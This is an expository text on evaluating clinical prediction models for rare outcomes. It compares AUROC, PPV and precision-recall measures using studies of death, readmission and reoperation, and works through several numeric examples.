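Richardson and colleagues used simulations to test whether a rare outcome inflates AUROC. They created three classifiers of different quality and ran each on datasets of 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. After 1,000 repetitions of each combination, the median AUROC of each classifier was the same at all three ratios, and the best classifier stayed ahead of the other two.

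This result follows from the simulation's design. Richardson and colleagues drew the negative cases' scores from the same distribution at every ratio so that only the ratio would change. Their simulation shows that rarity on its own does not raise the AUROC. In real populations, the negative cases' scores may change along with the event rate. Adding the 10,000 healthy patients in the previous section halved the event rate and raised the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.96. A rare outcome can therefore accompany a flattering AUROC when researchers test a model on many people who were never at much risk.

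*EveryQuery* (2026) provides a check on whether rarity by itself inflates the AUROC. It compares EveryQuery, a model trained on health records that can answer questions about many different outcomes, with a model that predicts by simulating how a patient's record will continue. EveryQuery had higher AUROCs for rarer outcomes in all three hospital datasets, with rank correlations between event rate and AUROC of −0.38 to −0.59. For the simulating model, the correlation was close to zero in one dataset (0.11) and positive in another (0.45), where it did worse on rarer outcomes. If rarity by itself inflated the AUROC, both models should have appeared to do better on rarer outcomes, because they faced the same event rates. The event rate alone therefore cannot explain EveryQuery's results.

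Van Calster and colleagues distinguish two versions of the complaint. The first is that the AUROC does not reflect how hard it is to achieve both a good PPV and a good sensitivity when events are rare. The second, a familiar one, is that it does not reflect misclassification costs. They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" on either count. They agree that the AUROC is an incomplete measure of performance, but say this is also true when the outcome is common.

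The defenders are right about what the number means. An AUROC of 0.92 means that 92% of pairs are in the right order, whether the event rate is 0.5% or 20%. It overstates performance only if read as a forecast of how many flags will be correct or how many events the model will catch. This is compatible with Saito and Rehmsmeier's own explanation that readers misinterpret specificity. The disagreement is partly about whether a measure is at fault when readers keep misinterpreting it.

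The critics have a better point about what researchers publish, because a reader who has only the AUROC and the event rate cannot calculate the PPV. Richardson and colleagues give an example in which the same point on the ROC curve has a PPV of 0.87 when there are nine negatives per positive and 0.39 when there are 99. They argue that the curve hides nothing, because anyone who knows the event rate can calculate the PPV from the sensitivity and false-positive rate. That works for a point on the curve, but many different curves have the same area, and even a reader with the full curve needs to know which point corresponds to the decision threshold.

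Richardson and colleagues also accept that the full AUROC can miss differences among the highest-ranked cases. They simulated two classifiers whose ROC curves crossed, and the area up to a false-positive rate of 10% distinguished them when the full area did not. That smaller area is a partial AUROC, so the objections to choosing its limits still apply.

### How many events a stable estimate needs

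An AUROC can also be wrong because a study has too little data. Researchers often confuse this problem with the argument about false alarms, because studies of rare outcomes often have few events. But a large enough database can contain thousands of events even when the outcome is rare.

The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the number of events because of how the AUROC is calculated. Each patient who died has a score, which is the share of survivors whom the model ranked as lower risk. The AUROC is the average of these shares. When there are thousands of survivors, each share is known almost exactly, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from averaging over a limited number of deaths.

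For the worked cohort, with 220 deaths and an AUROC of 0.92, a standard formula by Hanley and McNeil gives a standard error of about 0.013, or a 95% margin of roughly ±0.025. The standard error would still be about 0.013 if the 220 deaths were among 98,000 patients instead of 10,000, or among only 1,100, an event rate of 20%. With 40 deaths, as in group B, the margin for the same AUROC would be about ±0.06.

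This formula applies to a finished model that researchers test on new patients. When they develop a model and test it on the same dataset, a shortage of events also affects the model itself. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) examines that situation with records from the Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems. The models used 149 predictors to predict suicide attempts, which had an event rate of 0.92%. The study is a plasmode simulation, meaning the researchers repeatedly sampled real patient records instead of inventing the data.

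Minus's master's thesis, *Evaluation of Prediction Performance Metrics in the Rare Event Setting* (2023), describes an earlier version of the simulation in detail. The full dataset had one mental health visit for each of about 3.1 million patients. The predictors included age, diagnoses, medication, earlier self-harm and scores on a depression questionnaire. Minus drew training samples of 5,000 to 1 million patients and set the event rate at 0.46%, 0.92% or 1.84%, which gave between 23 and 9,181 events.

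On each sample, Minus fitted an ordinary logistic regression, a ridge regression (which shrinks the coefficients to limit overfitting) and a random forest. Ten-fold cross-validation then estimated each model's AUROC by training the model on nine-tenths of the sample and predicting outcomes in the remaining tenth, repeating this for each tenth. Minus compared this estimate with the model's AUROC on a separate test set of 1 million patients, and repeated the procedure 500 or 1,000 times for each combination.

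Some samples had the same number of events at different event rates, so the design could separate the effect of a low event rate from the effect of having few events. For example, 50,000 patients at 0.92% and 100,000 patients at 0.46% both provide about 460 events. If a low event rate itself made estimates worse, the second sample should give worse estimates. Minus found no systematic difference between such pairs, either in the average error or in how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the test-set AUROC.

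The accuracy of the cross-validated AUROC depended heavily on the number of events. With fewer than 200 events, it was often more than 0.1 away from the test-set value. With 46 events, the estimates for ridge regression spanned a range of about 0.25. With 460 events at the lowest event rate, the average error was below 0.001 for the more reliable methods, and the middle half of the estimates lay within about 0.015 of each other. Except in some of the smallest samples, cross-validation gave a slightly lower AUROC on average than the test set did, whereas critics worry about overestimates.

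Coverage of the confidence intervals was mostly between 90% and 95% for ridge regression and random forests once there were enough events, but it fell to 80–85% in the samples of 1 million. Minus attributes the drop to random variation in the test-set AUROC, which was no longer negligible once the intervals had narrowed to a width of about 0.01.

The journal version confirms that the AUROC's bias, variability and coverage depend on the number of events, not the event rate. It reports almost no bias with 1,000 events and concludes that researchers can use the AUROC "without concern" at that size. These results show when the estimate is stable, but not whether the AUROC is the measure a clinic needs. In the same simulation, the reliability of sensitivity depended on the number of events, and the reliability of specificity depended on the number of non-events. PPV and accuracy depended on the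 event rate even in large samples.

The figure of 1,000 comes from one outcome and one set of 149 predictors, so it is not a universal minimum. The number of events needed also depends on the modelling method. In the thesis, ordinary logistic regression did much worse than the other two methods when events were scarce. Its average AUROC on the test set was below 0.6 with 23 or 46 events, and its confidence intervals did not reach 90% coverage until there were 919 events. Even 919 events amount to only about six per predictor, and a common rule of thumb for logistic regression is at least ten.

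Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014) ranked the methods differently. They concluded that random forests, neural networks and support vector machines may need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression before the AUROC is stable and overfitting is small. Minus's random forests may have performed better because each final branch of a tree had to contain at least 100 patients, which limits how closely the model can fit the training data. Whatever the reason, a developer cannot apply the number of events required in one study to a different kind of model.

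Testing a finished model takes fewer events than developing one, because testing involves no fitting. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a margin of about ±0.04 around an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 events, and about ±0.01 with 1,000. At the worked cohort's death rate of 2.2%, the hospitals would need about 4,500 patients to observe 100 deaths and 45,000 to observe 1,000.

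## How AUROC behaves for death, readmission and reoperation

Models that predict death usually have higher AUROCs than models that predict readmission or reoperation, even when they use the same patients' records. Age and organ failure strongly influence who dies, and hospitals routinely measure both. Readmission and reoperation also depend on circumstances at home, technical details of the surgery and doctors' decisions, which records capture poorly.

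### Death

Death rates vary widely between settings. Valsamis, Sayers and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluation of comorbidity measures for predicting mortality and revision surgery* that 102 of 37,176 patients in England (0.3%) died within 90 days of a planned shoulder replacement. In the British audit, 8.1% of patients died within 30 days of emergency laparotomy. In a 2026 meta-analysis, *Prediction models for mortality in patients with sepsis*, the pooled death rate was 25.5%.

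The AUROCs do not rise and fall with these rates. For sepsis, the pooled AUROC on new patients was 0.79. *Early Prediction of Mortality Risk in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome* (2025) gives 0.80 for hospital deaths from this form of severe lung failure. *Models for predicting short- to long-term mortality in older adults* (2026) gives only 0.68 for the Nottingham Hip Fracture Score, which predicts death within 30 days. *Predictive Models of Morbidity and Mortality in Gynaecological Cancer Surgery* (2026) gives a range of 0.66 to 0.86 for death within 30 days of surgery.

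Patients are often easy to rank by their risk of death because those who die differ so much from the rest. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* (Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 881 patients discharged from the general medical wards of a hospital in Oman, 42 of whom died within 90 days. Those who died had a median age of 75, compared with 61 for the others. Their median level of albumin, a blood protein that falls in serious illness, was 28 grams per litre, compared with 39. About half depended fully on other people for daily care, compared with 18% of survivors. The best model using only information from admission had an AUROC of 0.82 for death.

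Part of the AUROC also reflects what doctors already expected. In the same study, 44% of the patients who died had a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 7% of survivors, and having such an order was one of the main predictors.

Physiological measurements help rank patients by risk only if they differ between patients. SOFA, a standard score of organ failure, had a pooled AUROC of only 0.64 in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome, all of whom have failing lungs.

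The Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT) shows how much a single model's AUROC can vary between patient groups. This British score uses the type and urgency of the operation, the patient's age and general health, and whether the patient has cancer. In *External validation of the Surgical Outcome Risk Tool (SORT)*, Oakland, Cosentino and colleagues (2021) tested it on 3,305 abdominal surgery patients in private hospitals. Of these patients, 29 (0.9%) died, and the AUROC was 0.90. They cite earlier values of 0.91 in mixed surgery and 0.70 in hip fracture patients, 5% of whom died.

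Case mix explains the higher AUROCs better than low death rates do. Hip fracture patients have similar operations at similar urgency, so several of SORT's inputs barely vary among them. Oakland and colleagues suspect that low death rates inflated the higher values, but two other studies they cite had death rates of 0.3% and 1.7%, and neither AUROC was above 0.85.

Even death needs a careful definition. SORT predicts death within 30 days, but Oakland and colleagues could count only deaths before discharge. Eight of their 29 patients died in hospital after the 30 days, and any deaths at home are missing.

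### A preoperative model tested on 206,353 patients

The AUROC of 0.956 in *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients* is at the top of the range, probably in part because of a wide case mix. The University of Pittsburgh Medical Center developed the model with data from 20 of its hospitals. The data included every procedure that involved the anaesthesia service, even those under local anaesthetic, and the planned operation is one of the model's inputs.

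After developing the model on earlier operations, the researchers ran it on 206,353 new patients between June 2019 and May 2020. They hid the predictions from clinicians, so the flags could not change anyone's treatment. Within 30 days 2,517 patients died, and the model had flagged 2,148 of them (85.3%). It had also flagged 17,550 of the 203,836 survivors. The PPV was therefore

2,148 / (2,148 + 17,550) = 10.9%,

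or about eight false alarms for each death it caught.

Most of the false alarms come from flagging so many patients, and a better model could hardly have improved the PPV with the same number of flags. The researchers set the threshold to flag the 10% of patients at highest risk, but only 1.2% of patients died. Even a model that ranked every death above every survivor would therefore have had a PPV of 12.8% (2,517 / 19,698).

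The flag still separates two very different groups, since only about one in 500 patients without a flag died. Pittsburgh uses the predictions to decide who needs medical preparation before surgery and in conversations about whether to operate at all. Eight false alarms per death may well be acceptable when deciding whom to prepare. But a patient discussing whether to have surgery needs to know that most people with the same flag survive, and they can't learn that from an AUROC of 0.956.

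The researchers also compared their model with the most widely used American surgical risk calculator, entering the data for 902 patients by hand. Their model had an AUROC of 0.945 and the calculator 0.897. The difference was only 0.048, but the PPVs were 15% and 8%, which means about six false alarms per death instead of twelve. Those PPVs are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 10–22% and 6–12%. The comparison also used patients from the institution where the model was developed, and the researchers had not yet tested it elsewhere.

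### Pinker, Rajkomar and the missing false alarms

The 2018 exchange about Google's model for deaths in hospital was also about the number of false alarms. Pinker quoted a news report that the model scored "0.95 out of a perfect score of 1.0", and warned that the public would take this to mean a flagged patient had a 95% chance of dying. Pinker argued that the true figure could be far lower, and that nobody could tell because the developers had not reported the PPV.

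In *Reply*, Rajkomar, Dai and colleagues (2018) answered that they had reported positive predictive value (PPV) in another form. Their original article, *Scalable and accurate deep learning with electronic health records*, gives a work-up-to-detection ratio (1/PPV), the number of flagged patients a team must assess to find one who will die. Twenty-four hours after admission, the ratio was 7.4 at one hospital and 8.0 at the other, so the PPVs were about 14% and 13%. For an older early-warning score, the ratios were 14.3 and 15.4.

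They also corrected Pinker's misreading of 2.3% as the share of patients who died within 24 hours. About 2% died at any point in their hospital stay.

Pinker was therefore wrong that the information was missing, but right that readers could not get it from the AUROC. Rajkomar and colleagues agreed that the AUROC has limitations and complained that many news reports had confused it with accuracy. But their blog post for the public had called it "the most common way to assess accuracy".

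Pinker also asked how many of the flagged patients clinicians would have recognized as high-risk anyway. The reply did not settle this question, and answering it would require a record of the clinicians' own predictions.

A model with the same AUROC raised far fewer false alarms in a higher-risk group. *Continuous predictive mortality risk monitoring after allogeneic hematopoietic stem cell transplantation* (2026) describes a system that monitors patients for 100 days after a transplant of blood-forming cells. It raised only about one false alert for each true one, although its specificity of 92% was almost the same as the Pittsburgh model's 91%. The reported figures imply that about one in ten of these patients died, compared with one in 80 in Pittsburgh.

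### Readmission

Readmission is more common than death in most settings. *Timing of 30-Day Hospital Readmission Risk and Its Implications for Clinical Utility* (Alkayali, Fu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 617,841 discharges from the 19 Mayo Clinic hospitals in the United States, and 16.3% led to a readmission within 30 days. With 277 candidate predictors, the model had an AUROC of 0.796. The same kind of model fitted to a second American database had an AUROC of 0.781.

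Those are good results for readmission. *Predicting 30-Day Readmission After Stroke* (Kalra, Fakoori and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies with a readmission rate of 12.9%. The AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a pooled value of 0.69. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), *AI/ML driven prediction of COPD exacerbations and readmissions* (2025) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.73 from four studies.

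Some of these figures would probably be lower in new patients, since only one of the 15 stroke models had been externally validated. In *Derivation and Validation of Prediction Models for Prolonged Length of Stay* (2025), a readmission model for older people with diabetes had an AUROC of 0.77 on internal validation, but 0.63 and 0.67 in two external datasets.

Readmission seems harder to predict than death. Al Wahaibi and colleagues used the same 881 patients for both outcomes, and their best admission model for readmission had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.82 for death. The AUROC for death is imprecise because so few patients died, but larger datasets show the same pattern. *Predicting Early Unplanned Readmission to Critical Care Units Using Machine Learning* (2026) cites work on more than 400 intensive care units, where the AUROC was 0.92 for death after discharge from the unit and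 0.71 for early readmission.

One reason is that a readmission requires somebody to seek help and a doctor to judge that the patient needs a bed. Those choices depend on who is at home, whether follow-up appointments happen and how the local hospital works. In the Mayo Clinic data, the strongest predictors were where patients went after discharge, their existing illnesses and how often they had used hospitals before. Vital signs, laboratory results and medicines added less. The case mix is also narrower than in studies of death in hospital, because every patient was well enough to leave.

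The critical care article suggests that AUROCs are modest because the outcome itself limits them, and that collecting more data will not raise them. Kalra and colleagues blame missing information, such as social circumstances and care after discharge. Their evidence partly supports both views. Models with thousands of variables did no better than simple ones, and machine learning did not consistently beat regression, so more data of the same kind does not seem to help much. Adding a relevant measurement can help. Models that included stroke severity had a pooled AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.64 for those without it, although the comparison is between different studies and other differences between them could explain part of the gap.

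### What counts as a readmission?

A patient who dies at home five days after discharge can no longer return to hospital. A simple yes/no model treats this patient as a non-event, just like someone who made a full recovery. To see the effect on the AUROC, suppose that of 1,000 patients 150 return, 30 die first, and 820 do neither. A model might rank the returning patients above the 820 in 75% of pairs, but above those who died in only 40%, because the latter were at least as ill. The AUROC is then

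(0.75 × 820 + 0.40 × 30) / 850 = 0.74.

Without the deaths, the AUROC would be 0.75, so they lower it only slightly. If 200 patients died first instead of 30, and 650 had neither outcome, the AUROC would be 0.67.

In the Mayo Clinic data, deaths made up about 3% of the discharges without a readmission. Alkayali and colleagues treated death as a competing event, so their model accounted for patients who died before they could return. At 30 days, this model and a yes/no model of readmission both had an AUROC of 0.796. In the second database, the yes/no model had a lower AUROC, at 0.755 compared with 0.781.

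Counting planned returns as readmissions can raise the AUROC without making the model any better at finding avoidable readmissions. For example, a child who comes back every three weeks for chemotherapy is easy to identify from past admissions, but there is nothing to prevent. *Validation of 30-Day Pediatric Hospital Readmission Risk Prediction Models* (2025) counts every return to the same children's hospital, including scheduled ones, and reports AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. *Machine learning predictions of unplanned readmissions using electronic medical records* (Havranek, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the US Medicare definition, which covers only unplanned readmissions.

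Many authors do not say which choice they made. Kalra and colleagues found that stroke studies were inconsistent in reporting how they handled planned returns, transfers between hospitals and deaths. Al Wahaibi and colleagues counted emergency department visits as readmissions, which helps explain their high 90-day readmission rate of 33.4%. When they checked the dates in their records, they corrected the readmission label for 38 of 935 patients, but the death label for only seven.

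### What a modest AUROC can support

A hospital with few follow-up nurses needs a high-risk group in which enough patients would be readmitted to justify the nurses' time, even if the model does not rank every patient correctly. Alkayali and colleagues calculated the PPV for programmes that could take the 5%, 10% or 20% of patients with the highest predicted risks. The last column is calculated from their PPVs and the overall readmission rate.

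| Share of patients selected | PPV for readmission within 30 days | Share of all readmissions in the selected group |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74.3% | 23% |
| 10% | 57.2% | 35% |
| 20% | 43.1% | 53% |

One readmission model had an AUROC of about 0.80, and three in four of the patients it ranked in the top 5% for risk returned to hospital within a month. The Pittsburgh model had a much higher AUROC, but only one in nine of the patients it flagged died. The two hospital systems predicted events with very different rates and flagged different shares of their patients.

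The model was less useful for deciding when to intervene. Among patients still at home after the first week, the 5% ranked at highest risk had only a 16% chance of returning to the hospital during the second week. The figure was 13% for days 22 to 30. Alkayali and colleagues suggest that hospitals may need to recalculate the risk after discharge to plan later follow-up.

A high PPV does not show that the nurses can prevent the readmissions. If follow-up cut the risk by a fifth, a programme for the top 5% would need to treat about seven patients to prevent one 30-day readmission. Alkayali and colleagues took the one-fifth reduction from a meta-analysis of outpatient follow-up and present the result only as an illustration.

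A model with a lower AUROC has more limited uses. *Predicting unplanned readmissions in neurological patients* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.671 and concludes that the model is of limited use for individual predictions but can support exploratory work on which groups are at risk.

### Reoperation

Reoperation can mean an urgent return to the operating theatre for bleeding a day after surgery, or the replacement of a worn joint ten years later. In the shoulder replacement study, 1,219 of 37,176 procedures (3.3%) led to revision surgery over about ten years. *Machine learning models predicting risk of revision or secondary knee injury* (Blackman, Vivekanantha and colleagues, 2025) cites failure rates of 3.2% to 11.1% for reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee.

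Valsamis and colleagues used age, sex, general health and the reason for the operation to predict both death and revision. The AUROC (in the version for outcomes over time) was 0.76 for death within 90 days and 0.64 for revision. The patients who died were older and sicker than the rest. Those who had a revision were five years younger on average, had about the same burden of other illnesses, and were twice as likely to have had a partial replacement, which the models did not include. Predictors that work well for death may be of little use for predicting implant failure.

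Reoperation also depends on the surgeon's decision. Two patients with the same painful implant may have different recorded outcomes because one is fit enough for another operation and the other is not, or does not want it.

AUROC varies widely across the knee studies. In five, the best model's AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.997. In four others, which used large Norwegian or Danish registries, it ranged from 0.67 to 0.71. One of these four tested a Norwegian model on 10,922 Danish patients and found an AUROC of 0.68. Because the studies differ in outcome, follow-up and size, the registry results are not proof that the higher values are wrong, but an AUROC of 0.997 for such an outcome should be checked carefully.

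### Two small studies

In *Post-Operative Outcome Predictions in Vestibular Schwannoma Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, Dichter, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) studied surgery for a benign tumour on the nerve for hearing and balance. Of 1,783 patients, 151 (8.5%) had an unplanned reoperation. The researchers trained their model on 70% of the patients and tested it on the rest.

The reported rates match a test set of 535 patients with 45 reoperations. The model flagged 14 of those 45 patients, a sensitivity of 31%. It also flagged 65 of the other 490, so its PPV was 18%. Its AUROC was 0.63, give or take about 0.09 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. Its accuracy was 82%, while predicting no reoperation for anyone would have been 92% accurate.

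This result is weak, and it may still be too favourable because the most important predictors included the length of the hospital stay after surgery. Surgeons do not know the length of stay in advance, and a second operation during the same stay would increase it. The database also had no information on tumour size or location.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Development of a Machine-Learning Model of Short-Term Prognostic Prediction*, studied 112 patients who had surgery at a Seoul hospital for spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. For reoperation, their model had an AUROC of 0.952 and an accuracy of 93.5% on test data. But predicting no reoperation for all 112 patients would have been right in 94.6% of cases, because only six had one.

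The model seems to have flagged nobody for reoperation, which would give it the same test accuracy as the empty rule. Its training accuracy of 94.643% is exactly 106 / 112, the share of patients who had no reoperation, and its test accuracy matches 29 correct predictions out of 31. The reported specificity is zero in both cases. The simplest explanation for this is that the researchers treated "no reoperation" as the positive class.

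A model that flags nobody can still have a high AUROC. But if the test set had two patients with reoperations and 29 without, there were only 58 pairs of one patient from each group, and each reoperation accounted for half of them. Moving one of these two patients from the top of the ranking to the middle would lower the AUROC by about 0.25. The AUROC was also higher on the test data than in training (0.887), which is unusual and suggests that chance played a large part.

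Kim and colleagues tried to choose between seven algorithms with 13 types of patient data, but only six of their 112 patients had a reoperation. Six events are too few for that choice, though they are enough for a rough estimate of how often reoperation happens (about 2% to 11%) and can justify a larger study. The researchers added synthetic cases to the training data to balance the classes, but this adds no new information about who needs a second operation. Even if a finished model had a true AUROC of 0.80, an estimate from all 112 patients would have a margin of error of about ±0.22.

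Small studies often report higher AUROCs than large ones. *Machine learning for postoperative complication prediction and early recurrence risk assessment* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of complications after cancer surgery, found a pooled AUROC of 0.89 for studies with fewer than 200 patients and 0.76 for larger ones. Either overfitting or publication bias could produce such a gap, although their test for publication bias found none.

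### When the outcome is hidden among the predictors

A large sample does not prevent an inflated AUROC if the definition of the outcome overlaps with a predictor. A model published in 2026 predicted reoperation after infection following lumbar microdiscectomy, an operation on a slipped disc. Its AUROC was 0.996 in data on nearly 80,000 patients. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Letter to the editor*, pointed out that its predictors included postoperative infection.

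All 462 patients with the outcome had an infection, by definition, compared with 597 of the 79,408 others. Yan and colleagues showed that flagging everyone with an infection gives an AUROC of 0.996 and a PPV of 44%, almost exactly the published results. The model was supposed to guide counselling and prevention before surgery, when nobody knows who will get an infection. Patients who already have an infection all have the same value for this predictor, so it cannot be used to predict which of them will need another operation.

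### Why AUROCs for different outcomes are not comparable

The Pittsburgh researchers trained a second model on the same patients with the same method, but for a broader outcome, which was death or a major heart or brain complication, such as a heart attack or stroke. Its AUROC on the test data was 0.899, compared with 0.946 for death alone. The second model had to rank a different set of patients above the rest, so its lower AUROC does not mean that the researchers did a worse job.

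The same can happen without any change to the model. In the worked cohort, suppose the hospitals replace death with "death or readmission", and 1,000 of the survivors are readmitted. If the model ranks the patients who died above the event-free patients in 92% of pairs, and the readmitted ones above them in 65%, the new AUROC is

(220 × 0.92 + 1,000 × 0.65) / 1,220 = 0.70.

The predicted risks are unchanged. The AUROC is lower because most of the events are now readmissions, which therefore have the most weight in the average.

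An AUROC of 0.75 could be excellent for readmission but disappointing for death after mixed surgery, so the review of gynaecological cancer surgery lists its AUROCs separately by outcome. Two models can be compared fairly only if they use the same event definition and follow-up period, even when they are tested on the same patients.

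## Precision-recall area and F1 as replacements

Researchers who distrust the AUROC for rare outcomes usually use one of two measures that combine PPV with sensitivity. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes a model's whole ranking of patients, and the F1 score summarizes which patients it flags at a single threshold. Neither directly uses the number of true negatives, who make up 88% of the cohort in the worked example.

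### A ranked list of ten patients

The precision-recall curve plots PPV (precision) against sensitivity (recall) at every threshold. The AUPRC is the area under this curve, which equals the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. Researchers usually approximate it with average precision. They rank patients from highest to lowest predicted risk, calculate the PPV at each patient who had the event, and take the mean.

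Suppose a model ranks ten patients from highest to lowest risk of death, and the patients ranked second and sixth die. Flagging the top two gives a PPV of 1/2, and flagging the top six gives 2/6, or 1/3. The average precision is therefore (1/2 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.42. There are 16 pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, and the model ranks the patient who died higher in 11 of them, so its AUROC is 11/16 = 0.69.

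Van Calster and colleagues note that calculating the AUPRC is not straightforward. Joining the points of this curve with straight lines, for instance, gives an area of 0.26 instead of 0.42. The methods converge as the number of events grows, but in a small study the choice of software can affect the result.

### The event rate as the baseline

If a model ranks patients at random, the top 100 or the top 1,000 should have the same event rate as everyone else. The PPV then equals the event rate at every level of sensitivity, so the AUPRC equals the event rate too. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) includes a short proof of this. A random ranking therefore has an AUPRC of 0.022 in the worked cohort and 0.20 in a cohort where a fifth of patients die, while its AUROC is 0.5 in both.

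AUPRC values above the baseline also depend on the event rate. With the bell curves used earlier, the example cohort's AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to an AUPRC of about 0.39. If 20% of patients died and the model ranked patients equally well, the AUPRC would be about 0.78.

Published results show how misleading a direct comparison can be. In *Predicting Postoperative Mortality With Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted deaths within 30 days of surgery at a hospital in Taiwan. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* tested models that predict from microscope slides whether a breast tumour is positive for HER2, a protein used to guide treatment. The table compares the models from both papers with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model.

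| Prediction | Event rate | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after surgery | 1.3% | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| HER2-positive breast cancer | 21% | 0.71–0.74 | 0.41–0.45 |
| Malignant ovarian tumour (ADNEX) | 49% | 0.91 | 0.89 |

The surgical model has the lowest AUPRC but the highest AUROC. Its AUPRC is about 25 times its baseline, which is the event rate, while the HER2 models only double theirs. Dividing by the event rate does not make the values comparable either, because AUPRC cannot exceed 1 and the highest possible ratio therefore depends on the event rate. For ADNEX, even a perfect model would reach only about twice the baseline.

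*meval* (2025), a software toolbox for analysing model performance, includes a rescaled version that Flach and a colleague proposed. It replaces precision with a precision gain,

(precision − *π*) / ((1 − *π*) × precision),

which is 0 when precision equals the event rate *π* and 1 when every flag is correct. It rescales recall in the same way. This gives every population the same baseline, but the rescaled recall still depends on the event rate, so the areas are not fully comparable.

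The same problem can arise within one study. *Consecutive prediction of adverse maternal outcomes of preeclampsia* reports a model's AUPRC for each day from day 0 to day 13 to show how its discrimination changed. If the share of women with an adverse outcome differs from day to day, the AUPRC will change even if the model ranks the women equally well, so each value should be reported with that day's baseline.

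### The case for weighting the top of the list

A precision-recall curve shows the PPV, and therefore how many flagged patients clinicians must review to find each true case. An ROC curve does not show this directly. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, describes the AUPRC as far more informative than the AUROC when few patients have the event.

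The critics also argue that only the top ranks matter to a clinic with few places. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports both areas. It uses the AUROC to measure how well the model ranks all patients, and average precision to measure how well it concentrates true cases at the top of the ranking.

Chen and colleagues compared two neural networks on 16,267 patients, 215 of whom died. One of the networks also used the surgeon's free-text description of the diagnosis and planned operation. The AUROC was 0.964 with the text and 0.959 without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. But the AUPRC was 0.336 with the text and 0.319 without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference (0.008 to 0.037) excluded zero. The text therefore seems to have improved the ranking mainly among the patients with the highest predicted risk.

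At a 50% cut-off, the model with text had a PPV of 19%, meaning that 19% of the patients it flagged died. An AUPRC of 0.336 does not mean that a third of flagged patients die. The HER2 article also distinguishes AUPRC from PPV, and advises researchers to report both, with the PPV given at the chosen threshold.

### What each correction is worth

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, challenged the idea that AUPRC is the better measure for rare outcomes. Their first theorem writes both areas in terms of the false-positive rate:

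AUROC = 1 − average of (false-positive rate)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *π*) × average of (false-positive rate / share of patients flagged).

Each average uses the predicted risks of the patients who had the event as thresholds. In the list of ten, the thresholds for the two deaths give false-positive rates of 1/8 and 4/8, and flag 2/10 and 6/10 of the patients. The formulas then give 0.69 and 0.42, as before.

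The AUROC weights the two false-positive rates equally. The AUPRC divides each rate by the share of patients flagged at that threshold. The higher threshold flags a third as many patients as the lower one, so its false-positive rate gets three times the weight.

The second theorem concerns small improvements. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a patient without the event ranked immediately above a patient with it. The list of ten has two such mistakes, one at ranks 1 and 2, and the other at ranks 5 and 6. A developer can correct each mistake by swapping its two patients.

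| Ranking | Ranks of the two deaths | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Upper pair swapped | 1 and 6 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Lower pair swapped | 2 and 5 | 0.75 | 0.45 |

Each swap puts one more of the 16 pairs in the right order, so the AUROC rises by 1/16. Average precision rises by 0.25 for the upper swap and 0.03 for the lower one. According to the theorem, correcting either mistake always raises the AUROC by the same amount, but correcting the one with the higher score always raises the AUPRC more.

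The part about the AUPRC has exceptions when researchers calculate it as average precision. Moving the *j*th event from rank *k* to rank *k* − 1 raises the sum of the precisions by

*j*/(*k* − 1) − *j*/*k* = *j* / (*k*(*k* − 1)).

The gain from correcting a mistake depends on how many events are ranked above it, as well as on its rank. If the only two events are at ranks 11 and 13, moving the lower one up one place raises average precision by 0.0064, while moving the upper one up one place raises it by 0.0045. The lower correction gains more only when the list begins with a long run of false alarms. The theorem's ordering holds as long as the PPV does not rise further down the list, which it seldom does with a good model and many patients.

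McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on whether mistakes among patients with the highest predicted risks deserve more weight, not on class imbalance. They also reject the argument that AUPRC is better because its values are lower and look less optimistic. Raising the AUROC to a power greater than one would also lower it, without changing which of two models scores higher.

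They then searched for the origin of the claim that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. They used language models to help screen more than 1.5 million papers and checked the results by hand. Of the 424 publications that made the claim, 167 cited no source and 135 cited only works that do not make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended the precision-recall curve but never argued for the area under it. A clinician can read the PPV off the curve at a useful threshold, whereas the area averages over all thresholds.

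### Groups with different event rates

The third theorem applies this to two groups of patients. Suppose the predicted risks are perfectly calibrated in the first group, and its event rate tends to zero while the second group stays the same. Then the probability that the correction that raises AUPRC most lies entirely within the second group tends to one.

A calibrated model's predicted risks in each group must average to that group's event rate, so few patients in a group with a very low rate can have a high predicted risk. The highest-ranked patients therefore come mostly from the group with the higher rate, and correcting ranking errors among them raises the AUPRC most. McDermott and colleagues conclude that nobody should use AUPRC for evaluation where fairness between groups matters.

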